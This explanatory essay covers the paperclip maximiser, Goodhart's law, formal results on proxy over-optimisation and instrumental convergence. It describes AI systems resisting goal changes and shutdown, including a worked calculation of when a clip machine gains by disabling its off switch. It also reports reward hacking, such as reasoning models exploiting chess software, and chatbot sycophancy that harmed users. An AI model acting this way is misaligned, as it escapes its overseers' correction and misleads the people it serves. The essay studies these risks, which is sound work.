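# The paperclip maximiser: runaway optimisation of a literal goal, and who answers for the harm

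## The paperclip maximiser and Goodhart's law

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined, very capable artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In the story, the machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and humanity does not survive. Its makers meant no harm, and harming people is not its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, published the example in 2003. It has since become the standard example of how an AI could do enormous damage by pursuing a harmless-sounding goal literally.

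People who discuss the paperclip maximiser often cite Goodhart's law, which began as an economist's aside about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Combined with the thought experiment, it supports the argument that people can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they give a machine a measurable substitute, and the harder the machine works at it, the further the result can drift from what they wanted. The argument needs both ideas because the thought experiment starts with a wrong goal but gives little reason to expect one, while Goodhart's law supplies a reason but did not originally concern catastrophe.

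### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. This definition excludes chess computers and corporations. He mentions paperclips twice in the short paper, for a different purpose each time.

Paperclips first appear as evidence that a machine's motives need not resemble a person's. Bostrom thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence to have an arbitrary sole goal, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and to "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". He argues a little later that an agent with a single top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of acquiring a different one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips therefore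 has a reason to resist a new goal, even without pride or fear, because the change would leave the world with fewer paperclips.

Bostrom used this argument to reassure readers that a superintelligence that starts out friendly to humanity would stay friendly, since turning unfriendly would defeat the goal it already has. He limited the argument to systems with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Human beings, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have a top goal. Much of the later dispute about the thought experiment is about whether AI systems meet this condition.

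The second appearance explains how such a machine might come to exist. Its programmers mean well but get its goals badly wrong, and the machine goes on to convert the Earth and then space. Bostrom also described a failure in which the creators build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, and a subtler one, a "false utopia" that people might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. He still concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, would probably minimise the overall risk, because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

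Bostrom wrote that one should not necessarily think of a superintelligence as "a mere tool", because a general one could take the initiative and make its own plans, and that "autonomous agent" might describe it better. Picturing the maximiser as a very efficient tool therefore adds something that is not in the original. He was equally wary of anthropomorphism, which he called "a most fecund source of misconceptions" in this field. The choice between "tool" and "agent" matters for blame, because people hold a tool's maker or user responsible for the damage it does, but responsibility is harder to assign when an agent makes its own plans.

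A tighter definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. For Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, the machine is an agent that always takes the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. Its utility, meaning the score it gives to a possible future, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If a future contains n paperclips and they last t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ seconds, the score is

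U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the agent picks the action with the highest expected U, which is the average of U over the futures that might follow, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. It does not need perfect foresight. The rule covers only actions whose consequences it has already evaluated, so an agent with limited computing power can be a paperclip maximiser too.

The formula has no term for people. A plan that kills everybody scores the same as one that kills nobody if both make the same number of paperclips, and if the lethal plan makes slightly more, the agent chooses it. The formula also sets no number of paperclips that would be enough.

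### Who thought of it first

Nobody has settled who first thought of the paperclip example. The earliest known public mention is a post by Yudkowsky to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, which refers in passing to a computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August of the same year, but conference papers are submitted months ahead, so he may have written his version before March. The two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on two other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

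LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the web forum where much of the early discussion took place, has over the years credited the idea first to Bostrom, then to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list remark. According to the entry, Yudkowsky has since said he intended a different lesson, about a machine whose training leaves it with a goal that nobody gave it. The editors explain the choice of paperclips by saying that nobody is likely to build such a machine and that the goal, unlike curing cancer or winning a war, carries no emotional charge.

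An early objection came from Keith Henson, whom Yudkowsky (2004) answered on another mailing list that February. Henson suggested that a machine that considered what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and then question the need to fasten papers together at all and make magnetic media instead. Bostrom's argument about goals contains a reply. The machine may fully understand what people use paperclips for, but that knowledge would change its plans only if its goal depended on the use, and by assumption its goal is to maximise the number of paperclips.

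### Midas, the monkey's paw and the bottle factory

People feared getting exactly what they asked for long before computers existed. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and even his food turned to gold. Writers on AI still use his name. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from the book *God AI*, Walsh (2026) applies it to a badly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI to a disastrous result.

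The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, made the connection to automation more than forty years before Bostrom. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) compared learning machines to the magic in folk tales, which always grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener's industrial example closely resembles the paperclip maximiser. A bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

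Wiener concluded that people had better make sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". His warning concerned a machine that acts so fast, and so irrevocably, that nobody has the information to step in before it finishes. A badly stated purpose is survivable if somebody notices in time. The bottle factory ruins its owner because he learns of the problem too late, but it would stop at once if he threw the switch. Bostrom's machine is harder to stop, because it works against anyone who tries to correct it.

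### Goodhart's law

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, for many years an economic adviser at the Bank of England, recalls how the phrase came about. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they adopted targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had until then kept the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

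At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous, throwaway line, and by his own account he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Other people came to treat it as a law of social science.

In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, the economist G. R. Steele (1999) illustrates the mechanism with wedding rings. Couples buy rings before they marry, so ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants fewer births notices this pattern and restricts the sale of rings. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the number of births hardly changes. Ring sales collapse and no longer predict weddings or births, because the correlation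 depended on a custom that changed when the government restricted sales.

Nobody in this example cheats, but in other cases somebody often does, or at least adapts. Goodhart points out that a target gives the people under it an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also have an incentive to show success, so they may ignore manipulation when they see it.

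The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target. Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, discusses the auditing of British universities, where auditors looked less at students' education than at the institution's provision for it. Schools are a plainer example. According to Radix UK's *Big data*, exam results tend to rise over time because teachers teach to the test. The results therefore become a worse measure of what pupils can do.

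Both wordings concern a loss of information, which may do no damage. AI researchers use the law more widely, to include cases where optimisation causes harm. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a metric that can help to improve a system until people push it so far that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". On this account, early success with a metric is weak evidence that optimising it further will be safe.

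### Objectives, proxies and training by reward

An **objective** is what a system is built, trained or told to achieve, often a number to maximise. A **proxy** is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as a test score used to judge skill. A **misspecified objective** leaves out or misstates part of what its makers wanted. **Optimisation pressure** is how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well. A school under mild pressure to raise its scores might teach better, but under heavy pressure, with the same objective, it might drill past papers and discourage weak pupils from sitting the exam.

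In much of present-day AI, the pressure comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The system produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and a scoring rule gives it a number, the reward. A training program then slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Wiener described a similar but simpler method in 1960. Draughts-playing machines of the time rated each possible move by factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, a machine stopped playing, calculated which weighting of those factors was most closely associated with winning in its past games, and resumed play with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

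The designers of such a machine choose what counts as winning, and the search finds the strategy. This makes the method attractive, but it also means a misspecified objective can go unnoticed. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. He warned that if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under those rules but sacrifices national survival.

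Chatbots are a current example. Developers want honest and useful answers but cannot measure these directly at scale, so they may use user approval as a proxy and train the system to earn more of it. Users mostly approve of honest answers, but a user who holds a false opinion may prefer to hear it confirmed. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, such training can make a chatbot pander to a user's opinions, and this pandering has led to psychosis and suicide among users. The survey also covers **reward hacking**, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a program passes its tests without solving the problem.

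The same survey borrows a distinction from engineering between specification, which defines how a system should behave, and validation, which checks that this definition meets the needs of users, developers or society. A further step, verification, checks the finished system against the specification. The paperclip maximiser would pass verification because it does exactly what its specification requires. The fault lies in the specification, which somebody wrote before the machine existed.

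### What the story leaves open

Erik J. Larson argues in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) that we learn less about AI from thought experiments like this than about our own intuitions and fears. This is a fair challenge, and retelling the story doesn't answer it. An answer would need reasons to expect that a slightly wrong objective becomes dangerous when a system optimises hard for it, or that a machine with such an objective would gather resources and resist shutdown. It would also need evidence of what real systems have done.

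Yudkowsky, quoted by the economist Caplan (2016), says that the maximiser "doesn't hate you", but that you consist of atoms it could use for paperclips. Caplan, though sceptical of much of Yudkowsky's case, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". The maximiser is a **misdirected system**, which causes harm as a side effect of, or a means to, a goal that does not itself include harm. A **hostile agent** has harm to someone as part of its goal. The distinction makes no difference to the victims, who die either way, and it takes some argument to show why it should matter to anyone else.

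Bostrom's programmers meant well, and the machine did what they had built it to do, so it is not obvious that either should be blamed for the damage. A court might not need to assign blame before ordering someone to pay for it.

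## The view that a slightly wrong goal turns harmful when pursued hard enough

Bostrom's programmers made a big mistake. An objective that mentions only paperclips leaves out almost everything people care about, so it is not very surprising that a powerful machine serves them badly. AI researchers have more trouble with the claim that an objective with a small mistake, one that covers most of what people want but misses one thing, could still end in disaster if a system pursues it hard enough. Bostrom's "false utopia" is an example.

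The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The system runs down a variable missing from its objective whenever doing so yields a little more of something the objective includes. If people care about that variable, they may hate the result. Most of the dispute is about how often this happens and how bad the extreme values are.

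### A factory town with 100 units

A small example shows what the answer depends on. A town has 100 units of resources. It puts p units into paperclips and the other h = 100 − p units into everything else: food, housing, hospitals. The machine in charge has p as its proxy. Suppose that the true value of a division, for the people who live there, is

V = ln p + ln h

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more and more slowly as a quantity grows, and it falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. The last column of the table replaces the logarithms with square roots, which also rise more and more slowly but equal zero when the quantity is zero.

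| Clips (p) | Everything else (h) | ln p + ln h | √p + √h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 | 12.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 14.14 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | 12.65 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 10.95 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 | 10.10 |

If the town starts with 10 units in clips, the machine raises value until the split is even, and anyone checking on progress up to then would conclude that the proxy was sound. At 90 units in clips, value is back where it started. The last step in the table raises clip production by 1 per cent and takes value from 4.60 to roughly zero. Each time the machine then cuts h to a tenth, value drops by another 2.3, while p can never pass 100.

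With square roots, the best division and the early improvement are the same. The town still ends up worse off than it started, but value never falls below 10, even when every unit goes into clips.

Both columns describe the same machine making the same mistake, and differ only in how running out of a good affects people. Logarithms suit goods like food or breathable air, because no number of paperclips makes up for having none, while square roots suit things people would miss but could live without. An argument that a faulty objective leads to catastrophe therefore needs a premise about how much people need the missing good, as well as one about the machine.

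### When leaving something out is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this kind of example. In their model, the state of the world consists of L attributes, and people want more of each. A robot is given a proxy for what people want, but the proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world bit by bit to make the proxy as high as it can.

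They first prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. This does not show that the final state is bad, since the minimum might be quite acceptable.

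The main theorem adds two conditions. First, for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that any state far enough out in any direction is either impossible or worth less than u. Second, some attribute left out of the proxy must have a low enough floor. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy without end brings value down to u or below, however low u is, provided the floor is low enough for that u. This holds whichever attributes the designers included and whichever algorithm the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse: where compactness fails, a robot can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

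The logarithmic town meets both conditions. The square-root town fails the condition on the floor, because h cannot go below zero and value at zero is still 10. A reviewer for the 2020 NeurIPS conference, where the paper appeared, paraphrased the theorem roughly as follows: an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if the space contains an arbitrarily bad region. The paraphrase is a little unfair, since the theorem also establishes that the robot will go to that region, but it is right that the result depends heavily on such a region existing.

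Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each quantity is 5. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens with a proxy made of any other pair. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the total ends at about 14, which is a loss but hardly a catastrophe.

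Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. First, it does not guarantee harm, because people can still gain if a minimum of what they value is protected. Suppose the logarithmic town protects 1 unit of h, everything other than clips, by some means the machine cannot get around. The town starts with 5 units in clips, 5 in h and 90 idle, which gives a value of 3.22. The machine ends with 99 in clips and 1 in h, which raises the value to 4.60, so the town gains even though the objective is incomplete. Second, compactness excludes too much, because it rules out every scale of value that has a lower limit, and a proxy can plainly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

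Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible world with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy to the end then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Both versions of the town satisfy the condition if they start at 10 and 90, but the town with idle resources does not. The conclusion is weaker than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, "worse than now" instead of "as bad as you like", but the premise is much easier to believe. It requires only that people can rank possible worlds, without putting numbers on them. Like the original theorem, the result concerns the long run and does not establish how long the good period lasts.

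The assumption that more of one good always means less of another has also drawn criticism. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's (2023) blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that it rules out gains for everyone, which are common in real life. For instance, healthy, well-fed workers make more paperclips, so a clip-maximiser would have a reason to feed them. But the commenter grants that once an optimiser has used up all such gains, only trade-offs remain. A system that optimises hard enough should reach that point, and it would stop feeding the workers once it could make more paperclips by using the food another way.

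Such models do not by themselves establish that a slightly wrong goal would end humanity. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises the question of which models would be informative about an extinction-level version of Goodhart's law, and notes that earlier work, including this theorem, did not address it. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can end up better off if they keep revising it and the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for them to react and does not obstruct the revisions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among the arguments for limiting how hard AI systems optimise.

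### Four forms of Goodhart's law

A proxy can go wrong in ways other than omission. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law by what causes the measure to diverge from the goal, and all four can occur in a paperclip factory.

The **regressional** form comes from noise. Suppose the factory's owner tests 500 designs of clip machine for a week each and buys the one with the highest output. That machine is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky week, so its output is likely to drop. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, so selecting for a high M selects for a high error as well as a high G. This problem affects every inexact measure, but it is fairly manageable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests correcting for it with Bayes' rule, which here means discounting an impressive score by the amount that luck usually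 contributes.

In the **extremal** form, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. At ordinary speeds, a faster press makes more good clips. The factory's software extrapolates and runs the press at ten times its usual speed, where the wire overheats and the clips snap. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. Sometimes the rule was always too simple, but its error was too small to notice in the observed range. In other cases the relationship changes at some threshold, as when wire softens above a certain temperature. Such failures are hard to foresee, according to *Embedded Agency*, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up, so good results at normal speeds are weak evidence that higher speeds are safe.

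The **causal** form arises when somebody acts to change the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Electricity use is a good guide to how many clips the factory is making, because the presses consume most of the power. But an owner who tries to get more clips by driving up electricity use can leave the heaters on all night, which raises the meter reading without raising production. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a similar problem for chatbots. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

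The **adversarial** form needs a second party with goals of its own. Suppose the owner pays workers for each bent clip they hand in, hoping to clear out the defective stock. The workers start bending good ones. Manheim and Garrabrant name this kind of case after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The adversarial form can also occur without a bounty, as when a wire supplier learns that the factory grades wire by its shine and polishes brittle wire.

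An AI system can itself be the second party if it manipulates the measure its makers use to judge it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not apply to stronger ones. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Maier, Maier and David cite a test in which stronger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, had to beat a chess program and often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win.

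*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to the scheme on two grounds: "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use, and the original law does not seem to have been about regressional effects. The second objection seems historically right, since chance did not cause the problem Goodhart described at central banks. It also matters in practice, because a reader who hears that Goodhart's law is unavoidable may conclude that disaster is too, when the unavoidable form, the regressional one, is usually mild.

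### Light tails and heavy tails

Whether noise is mild depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a machine scores many possible plans, and each plan's score U is its true value V plus an error X. Let V and X be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, value and error each account for half of a plan's score on average, so a plan that scores 6 has an expected value of 3, and one that scores 20 has an expected value of 10. High scores overstate a plan's value, but choosing a plan with a higher score still gets people more of what they want on average.

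Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extremes become rare more slowly than under any exponential decline. For example, if the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x² for any x of 1 or more, one plan in 100 has an error above 10. With true value still normal, fewer than one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. A plan that scores above 10 therefore almost certainly does so because of error.

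| Plans with a score above | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The average value over all plans is 0, so the strictest selection gains almost nothing and does worse than gentler selection. Thomas and Kwa explain the difference between bell curves and heavy tails by considering the most likely way for value and error to add up to a high total. With bell curves, both contribute, because a very large amount of either is so rare. With heavy tails, one is enormous and the other is ordinary, and if the error has the heavier tail, the enormous one is the error.

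Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this in general. They assume that value and error are independent, that value has a finite average, that the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and that value's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. Under these assumptions, expected value returns to its level without selection as the required score rises. If instead the error's tail is light enough, roughly lighter than any exponential, and value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit.

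They call the bad case "catastrophic", a strong word for ending up no better off than at the start. A commenter on the 2023 post made this complaint and imagined an AI company reading the theorem as proof that the worst case does no harm. The writers replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that with independent errors the result cannot be worse than no selection at all. But they said "no selection" might itself be grim for a superintelligent system, if a random choice among everything it could do would put the world into a random state.

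The theorem applies to a common way of training chatbots. Developers reward a model with scores learned from human ratings, and often penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will avoid outputs whose reward is badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a worthless reply scores a million, and the model gives it once in every 100,000 answers. The average score rises by 10, but the penalty is tiny, because the model otherwise behaves as before and because heavy tails mean that such replies were not extremely rare in the original model. By giving replies with ever higher scores ever less often, a model can raise its average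 reward without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero.

The errors may be less severe in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimising hard for a learned reward eventually lowers true quality, which should not happen if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that they are not independent.

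Independence turns out to matter a great deal. Take a scorer that judges excellent and terrible plans perfectly and makes errors only on mediocre ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Let these errors be normal, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. This scorer sounds better than one that makes the same errors on everything. Yet a plan that scores 8 is nearly always a mediocre plan with a lucky error, because an error of 7 or 8 is far more common than a true value of 8. However high the score, expected value never climbs beyond the mediocre range, whereas with the same errors on every plan it would grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limiting value as 0. It should be 1, since the best of the mediocre plans need the least luck, but the point survives.)

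Another commenter on the 2023 post raised a different objection to the independence assumption. Smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than actual people. This kind of error does not behave like random noise; it appears when an optimiser pushes to extremes, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal form.

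El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when extreme optimisation achieves nothing and strong when it does harm. In the strong case, a higher score among the top scores goes with a lower true value. In their model, normally distributed errors give only a very weak version of the law, while errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's give the strong version. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal.

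Maier and colleagues make the most sweeping argument from these results. They argue that nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so nobody can measure the tail of the error and therefore find out in advance where more optimisation begins to do harm. They conclude that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need to limit optimisation on principle. Their reasoning about what can be known in advance is hard to fault, but their conclusions need more support, because a tail of unknown weight may not be heavy. They also argue, as Russell does, that a proxy for human preferences leaves many dimensions unconstrained and the error can grow along any of them. This argument has some force, but it does not establish how heavy the tail is.

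### Whether human value is fragile

The main objection to this view is that a nearly right goal might give a nearly right outcome. Engineers rely on approximations, for example, and most bridges stand. Those who think AI is different usually appeal to Yudkowsky's idea that human value is fragile, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines at length in *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system with detailed inheritance from human morals shapes it. As evidence, he describes futures with one thing missing. Without boredom, people might replay a single perfect experience for ever. Without contact with reality, they might live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. Without consciousness, a civilisation could flourish with nobody there to enjoy it.

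Carlsmith finds that the nearest thing to a formal argument for this view is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A slightly wrong measure of value may track true value well among the options people normally consider, but extreme optimisation searches a vastly larger space, where the correlation may not hold. If it fails completely, one should expect the outcome that scores highest on the wrong measure to have about as much true value as a random point in that space. Most random arrangements of matter are worthless, so the outcome probably is too.

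Carlsmith says this argument is not airtight, because it assumes the breakdown without showing when and why it happens. Carlsmith also cites the researcher Katja Grace's remark that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific sorts of "slightly different". Each example leaves out a whole component of value, as the paperclip town leaves out h. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise covers proxies that leave something out entirely.

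The town can also show what happens when the objective includes both goods. Suppose the objective is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln h, which favours clips more than it should. The machine settles at p = 60, where true value is 7.78, against a best possible 7.82. This nearly right goal gives a nearly right outcome, however hard the machine pursues it. Without the logarithms, the objective becomes 0.6p + 0.4h. Every unit moved into clips then adds 0.2 to the score, so the machine moves all of them, and true value falls without limit. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same result. The first objective is safer because it reflects the fact that a good becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, which the second omits. "Slightly wrong" is therefore too vague to settle the question, because the apparent size of an error doesn't reliably show whether extreme optimisation will make it harmful.

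Carlsmith tests how much the fragility argument proves by applying it to disagreements between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily accept endless repeated bliss, or life inside an experience machine. Their ideal futures are worthless by Yudkowsky's standard. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, on most everyday questions. But if each side could optimise the universe without restraint, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If a slight difference in values is enough for ruin, then most people are paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view.

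One could accept that conclusion, or hope that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, though Carlsmith regards that hope as a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Carlsmith suspects that much of the horror comes instead from imagining any single agent becoming all-powerful and rearranging everything to suit itself. People with different values manage to live together partly because none of them has that much power. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is limited comfort if AI systems come to hold nearly all the power and are indifferent to human welfare.

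A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument but draws a different conclusion. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with long-term goals that are not exactly right would, if it optimised hard enough, leave a world of roughly no value to people. But developers could instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue, which Carlsmith thinks leaves much more room for error. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no human would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Similarly, an AI with rather strange motives would be safe if it behaved acceptably in the dangerous situations it actually met. The comparison is limited, because a flawed image classifier does not try to stop anyone from fixing it, as an AI with strange motives might. Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous"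 to rely on systems smarter than people, with strange motives, to turn down chances to take power.

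## The view that almost any goal leads to gathering resources and resisting shutdown

Carlsmith's worry about machines that must turn down chances to take power depends on their having a reason to take it. The results in the last section do not show that they would. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot uses up whatever its proxy omits, but their theorem does not cover a robot that seeks more resources or resists people trying to correct it.

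The usual argument for this view is **instrumental convergence**, the thesis that many different final goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because intelligent systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers take care. He called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but objected to the word because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Filing a tax return, for example, helps people pursue all sorts of goals by keeping them out of trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

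### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom pairs this idea with the **orthogonality thesis**, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could therefore be brilliant at engineering and have no final goal except making paperclips.

Bostrom answers the objection that a really intelligent being would realise that paperclips don't matter. He could appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anybody to act without some desire, but he doesn't want to depend on Hume being right. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain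 in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom needs only the weaker point that such a man could be very good at getting what he wants.

The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are likely. Bostrom adds that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow mentions a doubt on the other side: a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible goals.

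### What almost any goal needs

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Instrumental Convergence*, imagines landing on a distant planet and finding giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. A visitor could tell that somebody had built the structure for a purpose without knowing what it was, because builders with many different aims would use such cables. Bostrom similarly argues that a superintelligence, whatever it wanted, would probably be more likely to get it by staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its thinking and technology, and controlling more resources.

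He qualifies nearly every item on this list. Software can copy itself, so a program may have no reason to preserve one particular copy, provided that something with the same goal survives. An agent might change its goals on purpose, for instance to convince others that it will keep a bargain. Intelligence also uses resources, and an agent may not always need it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

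Bostrom's argument about resources depends on how easily a machine can acquire them. A machine able to build one spacecraft that copies itself could start colonising the universe with a single launch, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could use further resources to keep checking the count, because each check makes success very slightly more certain. It would continue only while it had nothing more useful to do and checking didn't set back any of its goals. Bostrom accepts that the argument is weaker for machines that can't expand easily and for those with rivals of similar power.

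### A machine with an off switch

To see how the shutdown argument works, suppose a machine makes 1,000 clips a day. Each day there is a 1 per cent chance that its owners permanently switch it off before it makes any. It can disable the switch immediately and permanently, but it would lose five days' output by doing so. Its only goal is to maximise the expected number of clips over the next T days.

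If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 99 per cent chance of working on the first day, 0.99² on the second, and so on. The two plans therefore yield

leave the switch: 1,000 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵀ) = 99,000 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ)

disable the switch: 1,000 × (T − 5), for T of 5 or more

| Days ahead (T) | Clips if it leaves the switch | Clips if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,850 | 0 |
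| 30 | 25,800 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 62,800 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 995,000 |

Disabling the switch benefits the machine only if it looks at least 33 days ahead. A machine that looks only five days ahead gains nothing from disabling it, and neither does one that can finish its job this afternoon. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning its own mind would only delay the delivery.

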